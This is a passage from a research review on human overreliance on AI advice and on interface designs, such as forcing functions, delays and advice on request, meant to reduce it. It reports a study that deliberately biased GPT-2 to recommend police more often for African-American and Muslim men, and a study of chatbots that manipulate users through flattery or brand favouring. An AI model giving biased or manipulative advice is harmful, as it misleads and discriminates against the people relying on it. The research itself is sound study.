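Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions make it harder to rely on the AI, which fits their own account. Requiring people to give a reason might do this, for instance, if they find it harder to justify advice they haven't read. A forcing function's success therefore doesn't show which account is right.

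Making AI answers easier to check has limited effect when people see no need to check them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbots for information search, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but overreliance persisted. Some people trusted the chatbot too much to check its answers, and some asked the same chatbot to confirm them.

The way people are paid can affect whether they accept wrong AI advice. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with AI advice, under one of three payment schemes with the same maximum pay. The standard scheme paid 6 pence for each correct answer. The other two paid 3 pence plus a bonus for correct answers that people worked out independently. A 3-pence bonus available on every image led people to sacrifice accuracy for the bonus. A 6-pence bonus available only when the AI had low confidence,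 and so was likely to be wrong, reduced overreliance and improved overall performance.

A warning can interrupt people and inform them at the same time. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) tested a browser tool that detects manipulation by a chatbot, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Warnings shown when the tool detected manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures.

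The added requirement to write a response had no detectable benefit, which may mean that the information in the warning mattered more than the interruption. But the experiment split 150 people among five groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Which results separate the accounts

Both accounts can explain the effects of payment. People might check more because more is at stake or, as Shaw and Nave suggest, because incentives and feedback prompt deliberate thinking.

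The comparison between drawn and written paths distinguishes between the accounts better. Both versions showed the AI's route and neither interrupted anyone, but people caught more mistakes when the route was drawn, which made it easier to check. The dual-process account doesn't predict this unless the drawn path also attracted more attention, which it may have because it lay on the maze itself. The results for maze size also favour the effort-cost account, though people already overrelied less in easy mazes, so an explanation had less overreliance to reduce.

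No experiment described here supports the dual-process account as directly. A good test would interrupt people without giving them new information, changing their pay or making checks easier. If overreliance fell, the drop would be hard to explain with the effort-cost account. *Counting the Bandages* also suggests varying the stakes or telling people how often the AI errs, since even workers with accurate beliefs would check little when mistakes have almost no consequences for them.

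The two-system picture has critics in psychology too, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that the evidence for two separate systems was weak. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules and rest on common principles. Melnikoff and Bargh objected in 2018 that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together. For example, an experienced driver steers with little effort but still does so intentionally and with control.

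Interruptions could still help despite these criticisms, since people can think more or less carefully even if they don't have two separate systems. But the criticisms weaken the assumption that interrupting someone will start a different and better kind of reasoning. A person who believes that the AI is usually right can think for thirty seconds and still accept a wrong answer because of that belief.

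## The 2021 experiment with AI advice and a 2026 test on biased advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether interrupting people reduces overreliance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to make each meal lower in carbohydrates. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

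In most versions of the task, a simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. The explanation for each replacement gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and a flavour similarity score. The researchers calculated this score by dividing the number of flavour molecules that two ingredients share by the number that occur in either. For example, two ingredients that have 40 flavour molecules between them and share 10 score 0.25. The best replacement had the highest harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, an average that is high only when both numbers are high.

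In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. For example, if a plate held salmon, carrots and rice, the AI might list only the salmon and carrots, and suggest replacing the carrots. People could catch this mistake without adding up calories, because the rice was in the picture but not on the list. So checking the advice probably took less effort than Vasconcelos and colleagues assumed when they used this experiment as an example.

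### The interfaces

Two explanation baselines showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. One of them also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs withheld the same suggestion and explanation at first. In one, participants had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. The researchers expected people to form their own guess during the wait and then check whether the explanation supported it. A final version of the task had no AI.

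The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different interface in each block. The first question in a block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the top scorer in each of three batches got another $3. With only one bonus for about every 87 people, most participants had little to gain from checking the advice.

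The researchers excluded 49 people who had mostly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. They also left out 12 who had seen only exploratory designs, which the paper doesn't report.

### Results with right and wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as with explanations alone.

| | No AI | Explanation baselines | Forcing designs |
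|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, AI wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong** | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals** | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing functions reversed just under half of the drop in accuracy caused by wrong advice. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, so presumably many participants who saw the AI's suggestion could have found it too.

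When the AI's advice was wrong, people chose the ingredient it recommended 64% of the time with explanations alone and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. They chose some other wrong ingredient about as often in both cases (27% and 26%), so those who stopped following the wrong advice seem mostly to have chosen the right ingredient.

Across all meals, however, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with explanations alone, which implies that forcing made them somewhat less accurate when the advice was right. Both groups did better than people without AI but worse than the AI itself, which chose the right ingredient 75% of the time.

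The results for the full task are weaker. People copied both parts of a wrong suggestion 30% of the time with explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forcing raised the share who got both parts right, but only from 3% to 9%. A person who noticed the missing rice still had to find the best of ten replacements for it, and the AI's explanation covered only replacements for the carrots. The choice of ingredient is therefore a better measure of whether people caught the AI's mistake.

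The experiment doesn't show which of the three forcing designs a designer should use, because their results did not differ significantly. The analysis of wrong advice covers 663 decisions, three per person for each interface they used. On average, about 44 people used each of the five interfaces with AI. With so few people, only a large difference between designs would have been clear.

This also limits what we can learn from the experiment about why forcing works. Of the three designs, the 30-second wait comes closest to a pure interruption, but the combined result doesn't isolate its effect, so the evidence on waits has to come mainly from other experiments.

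### Ratings of the interfaces

Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Explanation baselines | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They trusted the AI's suggestions** | Not asked | 3.91 | 3.72 |
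| **They would like to use the system often** | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| **The task was difficult** | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| **The system was complex** | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only complexity ratings differed significantly between the forcing designs and the explanation baselines. People rated forcing slightly lower for trust and preference, but these differences could be due to chance. They also found the task no harder with forcing. That is a little surprising if forcing made them think more, although a single question about difficulty is a crude measure of effort.

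The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the advice was wrong. But these correlations could arise even if forcing doesn't make anyone trust or like the system less. Someone who already distrusts AI will follow less of its advice with any interface, and someone who catches several mistakes may give it a lower trust rating afterwards. People who liked the system more were also worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right, which overreliance can't explain.

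Users of a real product might still resist these interfaces more than the participants did. Participants used each interface for 13 questions and knew they would soon be finished. An employee who has to wait 30 seconds before every decision may object to the delay after a month.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on a more serious decision in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition on Biased AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their 373 participants received biased AI recommendations when judging the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three forcing designs reduced the bias that the recommendations caused.

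An earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), shows how biased advice can affect decisions of this kind. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

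Some participants got recommendations from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create this bias. Other participants got recommendations from an unbiased version or had no AI.

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police on African-American or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the odds ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. If a clinician would call the police on 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means the clinician would call the police on about 40%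 of African-American men in the same situations.

Some participants saw a flag marking a call for risk of violence instead of a recommendation to call the police. With these flags, the biased model no longer caused significant racial or religious differences in participants' decisions. A flag isn't a cognitive forcing function, because it requires no extra step, but it leaves people to work out what the risk means for their decision.

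The flags may have worked partly by making people ignore the AI. Non-experts did not significantly follow the unbiased model's flags either, so they may have lost useful advice along with the biased advice. Clinicians did better, following the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model suggested.

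### Why forcing may have failed with biased advice

The meal experiment and the test by Vejandla and colleagues differ in several ways, so any explanation of their different results is tentative. The most likely reason seems to be the type of error. A person who looks carefully at the salmon, carrots and rice can see what the AI has missed, but biased advice may contain no visible mistake. A recommendation to call the police about an agitated man can look reasonable, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares it with the recommendations for other men who behaved the same way. A person who considers one case at a time may never make that comparison, even if they think about each case for a long time.

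Decisions about violence also leave more room for judgement. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, so a participant who doubted the AI could look for a definite answer, but a description of a man in crisis may support either decision. Someone who has just read that the AI recommends calling the police might take ambiguous behaviour as a sign of danger, and extra thought could then strengthen the effect of the advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with manipulative chatbots loosely fits this explanation. Requiring participants to write a response had no detectable benefit, and a product that a biased chatbot promotes can also be a reasonable choice.

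But people can become less affected by bias without recognising it. If participants' own judgements were fair, as they were in the experiment by Adam and colleagues, any forcing design that made them rely more on those judgements would have reduced the bias. The failure of the three designs would then mean that people kept using the recommendations much as before.

A lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. Cognitive forcing helped the ordinary online workers who judged meals. The clinicians in the hotline experiment had relevant experience, but biased recommendations affected them about as much as they affected non-experts. Knowing more about psychiatric emergencies may not help someone notice that an AI system treats two groups of patients differently.

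The number of participants is also an unlikely explanation, since Vejandla and colleagues had almost twice as many as the meal experiment. Even so, their result doesn't rule out a small benefit, because an experiment's ability to detect one also depends on how many cases each person judges and how many groups the researchers compare.

Forcing clinicians to think about each case is therefore a poor substitute for testing the AI for bias. A hospital or emergency service can compare the AI's recommendations across thousands of patients, which a clinician with one patient can't do.

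### Who benefits from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that forcing might mainly help people who already do well, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else. They therefore looked at whether its effects differed with Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Participants answered four questions from a standard questionnaire, and the researchers split them into two groups at the median score.

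Overall, the high group found the right ingredient in 67% of meals, compared with 44% for the low group. The table shows what each group did when the AI was wrong.

| | High group, explanations | High group, forcing | Low group, explanations | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient** | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| **Chose the AI's wrong ingredient** | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
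| **Chose another wrong ingredient** | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| **Got ingredient and replacement right** | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing benefited the high group more. Only that group improved significantly on the full task, but both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 percentage points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The researchers also analysed the groups separately, and a significant improvement in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

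The full task may also put the low group at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to forcing. With or without forcing, people in this group more often chose ingredients that were neither the AI's suggestion nor the correct answer. Some may have known less about food, and others may have clicked carelessly. Either way, they would have had trouble finding the best replacement even after spotting the AI's mistake.

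People high in Need for Cognition trusted the AI less with forcing than with explanations alone (3.56 versus 3.89) and liked the system less (3.44 versus 3.75). The low group's ratings did not change significantly. The evidence for a trade-off between effectiveness and approval is therefore strongest among people who enjoy thinking hard, perhaps because they resent being forced to do so. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people lower in Need for Cognition might accept and benefit from stricter designs.

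Later evidence on Need for Cognition is mixed. In the emergency experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, forcing was especially ineffective for people low in the trait, which agrees with the 2021 paper's conclusion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), people found shortest paths and corrected short texts with AI help, and those high in the trait benefited more from the AI's explanations.

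Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found no such advantage. Their 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications, either alone or with various kinds of AI advice. People with high and low Need for Cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental workload. The experiment didn't test the forcing designs from 2021, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, but it shows that Need for Cognition doesn't always predict how well people work with AI.

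Cau and Spano also discuss two experiments by Millecamp and colleagues in which people made music playlists from a computer's recommendations. In the first, people had to open the explanations themselves, and reading them made people with low Need for Cognition scores more confident and people with high scores less confident. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and Need for Cognition had no effect on how people perceived them. The trait may matter more when people have to do something to get information. If so, it would matter more for advice on request than for a fixed wait, which everyone has to go through.

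Need for Cognition may not be the most useful trait to measure. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) also examined actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, and found that it too may affect who benefits from AI support. That willingness seems closer to what a forcing function depends on, since someone can enjoy hard thinking and use it to defend an answer they have already accepted.

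## Showing advice only on request or in part

An interface that shows advice on request first presents the case without the AI's answer, which the user can get through a small action, usually clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues included this design in their 2021 experiment, but their results don't separate its effect from those of the other two forcing designs. The rationale, as stated in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), is that withholding a recommendation "forces" people to consider and weigh different options, though users can still click the button without doing so.

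An insurance clerk may have to decide whether a policy covers water damage to a kitchen. Her screen shows the photographs, the policy and a button that reveals the AI's suggestion. She might read the policy, decide that it covers the damage and never press the button. She might instead lean towards paying after reading it, then press the button to see if the AI agrees. Or she might press the button as soon as the case opens, as she has done with every case that morning.

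Only the clerk who thinks before asking uses a cognitive forcing function as its designer intended, because she has her own view to compare with the advice. If she would approve the claim and the AI suggests refusing it, she knows that one of them is wrong and can look for the mistake. If she decides without asking, the advice can neither mislead nor help her. If she clicks at once, she is in the same position as someone with an explanation baseline, except for the click, which takes a second and far less effort than reading the policy.

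### How often people ask

In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film questions, people with no money at stake pressed a button to see the AI's advice on more than five of the six questions. Because they pressed it almost nine times out of ten, the button couldn't withhold much advice. The researchers then ran another experiment that differed only in showing the advice automatically.

| | Advice on request | Advice shown automatically |
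|---|---|---|
| **Right answers, no money at stake** | 11% | 7% |
| **Right answers, money at stake** | 16% | 14% |
| **"I don't know", no money at stake** | 2% | 1% |
| **"I don't know", money at stake** | 8% | 7% |

The two columns come from separate experiments, so the small differences in favour of the button may be due to chance. Even if they are real, the button prevented little of the harm, since people without AI got about 27% right.

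People may ask for advice less often when they can work out the answer by thinking, which is hard to do when the question is about the colour of an animated turtle. On Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles, people consulted the chatbot only about half the time.

People who ask for AI advice often accept it unchanged. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiation with optional AI help, people who requested a proposal from an AI adviser submitted it unchanged 70.6% of the time. In another version, people received feedback only after drafting their own proposal, and 30.5% of them changed it. The two versions gave different kinds of help, so drafting first may not explain the whole difference. Deciding first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. With the same kind of feedback, people kept their first decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time, even when the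 AI recommended the opposite.

### The selection problem

Comparing people who pressed a request button with people who didn't is an unreliable way to judge the button, because the two groups also differ in other ways, and those differences can hide or imitate an effect of the advice.

Suppose experienced clerks get 90% of claims right and never ask for the AI's advice. New clerks always ask for it, and it raises their accuracy from 60% to 75%. An analyst who compares the two groups will find that clerks who asked were right less often than clerks who didn't, so the advice will look harmful even though it helped the new clerks.

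Self-selection can also make AI look more useful than it is. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 players over more than five years on Lichess, a chess site where anyone can have an AI analyse a finished game. Players who used the analysis seemed to learn from it. But motivated and stronger players used it more, and motivated players tend to improve anyway. Once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation, the average gain disappeared. These players got feedback after a game rather than during a decision, but people who can request advice during a decision also choose whether to see it.

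The problem also arises within one person's work. The clerk asks about the claims that confuse her, so she may make more mistakes on those than on the rest even if the advice always helps. This can affect some measurements of overreliance. For instance, Shaw and Nave's figures for how often people followed a chatbot's wrong answers cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult it. They probably felt less sure about those puzzles, so they might have followed a smaller share of the wrong answers if the chatbot had answered every puzzle unasked.

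Researchers can avoid selection bias by randomly assigning people either to see the advice immediately or to have a button that reveals it, then comparing everyone in the two groups, including people who never pressed the button. This comparison measures the effect of adding the button, but it doesn't show how the advice affected the people who asked for it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants said before each decision whether they wanted AI help, but the researchers acted on the answer only with a small probability. This let the researchers measure how AI affected both the decisions for which people wanted it and those for which they didn't. They found no evidence that people wanted AI more for the decisions on which its advice was more polarizing.

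*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that makes it harder to ask for optional advice. To see the advice, participants have to type a four- or six-character code within ten seconds. This lets the researchers record that someone wanted advice even if they ran out of time before getting it.

### An extra click before the answer

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Collins, Chen and colleagues tested whether making a language model's answer slightly harder to reach changes how people use it. They recruited 100 people to answer multiple-choice questions on four school and college subjects. Everyone had to press a button to see the model's predicted answer. After a short quiz, people in one randomly chosen group had to press a second button, but only in subjects where they had scored better than the model. A message beside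 this button compared the model's average score with the person's own and asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction.

The researchers lowered the model's accuracy in foreign policy and computer science so that it would be weak in some subjects and strong in others.

| Subject | Model's accuracy | People who faced the extra click (out of 53) | Accuracy, comparison group | Accuracy, extra-click group |
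|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US foreign policy** | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| **Mathematics** | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| **Computer science** | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| **Biology** | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

The extra-click group looked at the model's answers significantly less often in all four subjects, with no significant change in accuracy. The drop in biology was surprising because nobody had to click twice there. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned they were better than the model at mathematics may have assumed it was weak at biology too, or become more confident in themselves. At the end, the extra-click group guessed that the model would get 55% of biology questions right, compared with 60% in the other group. That difference is small and uncertain, but both guesses were far below the model's true accuracy of 90%.

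Adding a click for one kind of case may therefore discourage people from using good advice in another. The researchers measured no loss from this in the experiment, but with about 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a click. The second button came with a message about who was more likely to be right, and one participant called it "a major factor" in deciding not to look. The message might have worked as well without the click, which might have had much less effect on its own.

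A fall in clicks doesn't establish a fall in overreliance either. Collins and colleagues recorded only final answers, so they couldn't tell whether people who looked at a wrong prediction had changed their minds because of it. Some participants looked because they were stuck between two options, others to confirm an answer they already had, and a few from curiosity. After every question, participants also learned whether they had been right and, if they had looked, whether the model had been right. They could soon discover that the model was bad at mathematics, and looking at its answers was then less risky.

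Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment, among others, when they recommend an extra click to slow people down at critical points and reduce their reliance on AI. The experiment supports the claim that people consult the AI less, but it gives little reason to think they judge its answers better.

Comparisons within the 53-person extra-click group also have the selection problem. People who faced the second button in a subject looked at the model's answers less than those who didn't, but they faced it because they had scored higher than the model in the quiz. Collins and colleagues point out that such people may have been less inclined to click anyway.

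### Showing part of the explanation

A designer can also show some of the AI's output immediately and hold back the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in their 2025 experiments, in which 264 people looked for shortest paths and 210 corrected text. The partial explanations were meant to make people work out the rest themselves and notice errors as they did so.

Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Withholding part of the explanation therefore increased overreliance, since the test of withholding is how partial explanations compare with full ones. The comparison with no explanation is weak evidence about withholding, because a partial explanation also gives people extra information.

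This makes sense if people use an explanation to check the advice. Suppose an AI system recommends a route that takes a needless detour near the end. Someone who sees the whole route can compare the last stretch with the alternatives, but someone who sees only the first half has to work out the rest before finding the error. The drawn paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' hard mazes probably helped for the same reason.

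Explanations from a chatbot may work differently because they often consist of argument, which may persuade people without giving them something they can check, such as a source or a route on a map. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Hiding a chatbot's argument might therefore reduce overreliance, while hiding its sources would probably increase it.

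### Showing the reasoning without the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested AI advice that kept the reasoning but left out the conclusion. The reasoning still pointed to a particular answer, unlike in some other designs, which explain the considerations without favouring any answer. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the contents of two pictured jars, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans. People answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice was bad.

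One group saw ordinary advice. For another group, the advice on logic questions gave an argument for an option without naming the option, and the advice on jar questions gave every step of a calculation except the last. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jar questions, advice counts as "good" if it was closer to the true number than the person's first estimate, and a person counts as following it if they moved their estimate at least slightly towards it.

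| | Ordinary advice | Conclusion removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Logic: followed wrong advice** | 56% | 37% |
| **Logic: followed right advice** | 66% | 58% |
| **Jars: followed bad advice** | 85% | 57% |
| **Jars: followed good advice** | 91% | 67% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for right advice on logic questions. On the jar task, removing the conclusion made people follow less of both the good and the bad advice, by similar amounts. Final accuracy didn't change significantly on either task.

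Bo and colleagues think some people ignored the jar advice because the calculation didn't seem worth the effort, or because they were happy with their own estimate. Like the clerk who never presses the button, these people avoided some of the AI's mistakes by going without its help. Others did engage with the advice. Relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, people in this group spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice, on average, as people who saw ordinary advice. But the extra time didn't make their estimates noticeably better. Multiplying two numbers from the AI's calculation takes effort, but it doesn't test whether either number is right.

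A third group saw the ordinary advice followed by a standard reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this group followed wrong advice 44% of the time and right advice 71% of the time, a significantly better balance than with ordinary advice alone. The reminder withheld nothing and took people little extra time. There was no such improvement on the jars, and a single positive result among several comparisons could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people think better when they have to work harder to get the advice.

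This experiment asked people for a first answer. Removing the conclusion might have a larger effect in a product that doesn't, because people would have no answer of their own to fall back on.

### Whether people feel able to think alone

Withholding advice can make people think only if they are willing to try. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, writes that participants in the 2025 experiments engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt capable of reasoning independently and otherwise relied on the AI. This fits the reasons Collins and colleagues' participants gave for whether they clicked to see the model's answer. Several looked because they had no idea what the right answer was, and several others didn't look because they felt sure.

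People can reasonably decide when to ask for the AI's advice if they judge their own ability well. But a case may seem too hard even though they could have solved it, or at least got far enough to notice the AI's mistake. An optional button helps little in such cases because people who doubt themselves click it immediately.

de Jong also suggests that withheld advice may help new professionals develop their own reasoning, while experts who can evaluate advice directly may find it tedious. But new professionals are also the people most likely to feel unable to reason alone. A clerk in her first week, who doesn't yet understand the policy's exclusions, may gain the most from reading them and still press the button before she has read a word.

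## Delays before the advice and before the decision

A timer can slow down a clerk who would immediately press a button to reveal the AI's advice. Suppose her company replaces the button with a 20-second delay. The company could withhold the advice for 20 seconds after the claim opens, so that she sees only the photographs and the policy. Or it could show the advice immediately and lock the button that confirms her decision until the 20 seconds have passed.

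### What people can do with the time

A delay before the advice gives the clerk time to form her own view. She can read the policy, decide that it covers the damage, and then compare her answer with the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues designed their 30-second wait with this sequence in mind. Once the advice appears, however, she can drop her own answer and approve the AI's within a second.

A delay before the decision gives her time to examine the advice. If the AI suggests refusing the claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks, she can find that exclusion and check the photographs for signs of a slow leak. This should help most when the advice contains something she can check, as the drawn paths did in the maze experiments. But she sees the AI's answer before thinking about the claim, so she may look mainly for reasons to agree with it.

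A delay before the advice or before the decision doesn't make the user think about the case. She can answer an email or watch the seconds pass. While waiting for the advice, she may also assume that the AI is studying the case carefully and trust its answer more, so that delay could increase overreliance.

### A slower algorithm

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, tested delays before the advice. In studies online and in person, people did simple visual recognition tasks with help from an algorithm, whose speed varied between participants. People given a slower algorithm followed it more when it was good and somewhat less when it was bad. In interviews, the in-person participants often said they used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm made their estimates, and to compare the two.

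People probably used the delay to judge the advice, since their reliance on good and bad algorithms moved in opposite directions. If they had simply taken slowness as a sign of quality, reliance on both would have risen because a slow answer seemed careful, or fallen because it seemed incompetent.

Recognising a bad algorithm is easier than recognising a good algorithm's occasional mistake. Someone who notices that an algorithm is often wrong can ignore it without examining each answer, but avoiding overreliance on a mostly accurate AI system requires spotting the individual answers that are wrong. The effect on bad algorithms, which matters most for overreliance, was also weaker than the effect on good ones.

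Park and colleagues suggest that slower responses may be worthwhile for important decisions such as parole. But people can form a view of a picture in seconds, and a parole file takes much longer to read, so a delay that is long enough for a picture may be too short to help with a parole decision.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of giving people more time to decide after they have seen the advice. They treated overreliance as anchoring, a bias in which people start from a number or answer they have seen and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, so people stop when they reach an answer that seems plausible. On this view, people with more time should adjust further.

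Their model describes how someone combines evidence with an AI's prediction. Suppose a person must predict whether a student will fail a class. Let *E* be the odds of failing that the student's record suggests, *A* the odds that the AI's prediction suggests, and *P* the odds the person would have given before seeing either. The person's final odds are proportional to

*E*ᵅ × *A*ᵝ × *P*ᵞ

For a perfectly rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring means β is above 1, so the person gives too much weight to the AI's prediction.

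For example, suppose the record favours failing by 3 to 1, the AI predicts a pass, and the person has no prior opinion. If the AI is right two-thirds of the time, its prediction makes *A* equal to 1/2. A rational person gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and correctly concludes that failing is more likely. A person with β equal to 2 gets 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and follows the AI.

### Ten to twenty-five seconds per student

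In the first experiment, 47 online workers practised on 15 students and then made predictions for 36 more, with the AI's prediction on the screen. For eight of these students, the researchers turned a correct AI prediction into a wrong one. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine students, and couldn't move on early.

People disagreed with the eight altered predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). The experiment therefore supports a benefit but leaves its size very uncertain.

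Extra time made no visible difference on the other 28 students. The AI was wrong about seven of them, but people disagreed with only about a tenth of the 28 predictions, so they must have missed most of these mistakes. The researchers had chosen the altered cases so that people would know enough to catch the error, and extra time seems to have helped only with mistakes of that kind.

The results also don't establish that people were anchored. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its predictions in the main task were right. Someone who believed the 85% figure would set *A* at 15/85, or about 0.18, when the AI predicted a pass. In the example above, the final odds of failing would then be about 0.53, so a rational person would also follow the AI. Participants may have followed wrong predictions only because they overestimated the AI's accuracy.

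The time allowance was also a deadline, and the researchers chose 10 seconds as roughly the minimum the task required. People with 25 seconds may have done better because they weren't rushed, so the result doesn't show that adding a delay, such as a locked button, would help people who can already take as long as they like.

Two other experiments fit the idea that time pressure increases reliance on AI advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, average reliance was 0.55 under time pressure and 0.49 without it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who decided alone before seeing the advice overrelied slightly more under time pressure. The researchers didn't separately test hurrying people before and after the advice appeared,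 which would have helped show when extra time matters.

### More time when the AI is unsure

If people have a fixed amount of time for many cases, they may do better to spend it unevenly. Rastogi and colleagues proved that this is optimal, assuming that extra time makes people more accurate when the AI's confidence is low and less accurate when it is high. They then tested the idea on 479 people, who had ten facts about each student, while the AI had only seven of them.

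| Group | Time per student | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| **Equal time** | 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| **Random time** | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| **More time when the AI was unsure** | 25 seconds if unsure, 10 otherwise | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| **The same, with the AI's confidence shown** | 25 seconds if unsure, 10 otherwise | 61.9% | 43.8% |

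Extra time alone barely helped. Based on the first experiment, people with 25 seconds should have caught about seven or eight percentage points more of these errors than people with 17.5 seconds, but they caught only about one point more. Accuracy improved significantly only when the screen also labelled the AI's confidence as "low" or "high". No group saw these labels without the uneven timing, so the labels may have caused all of the improvement.

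People who got the uneven timing without labels also followed the AI's confident predictions slightly less often than people in the equal-time group (84% versus 88%). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that getting extra time only for doubtful cases led people to underestimate the AI. Designers who vary a delay from case to case may therefore unintentionally change what users think of the AI.

### Whether slower answers seem better

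Before chatbots became common, people seemed to distrust slow algorithms. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In two of them, participants read about forecasts of students' success or product sales that came "immediately" or "after a long pause". They judged slow forecasts from an algorithm to be less accurate than fast ones, but slow forecasts from a person to be more accurate. In both cases they thought a slow response meant more effort. But they expected forecasting to be easy for an algorithm, so they didn't take its extra effort as a sign of a better forecast.

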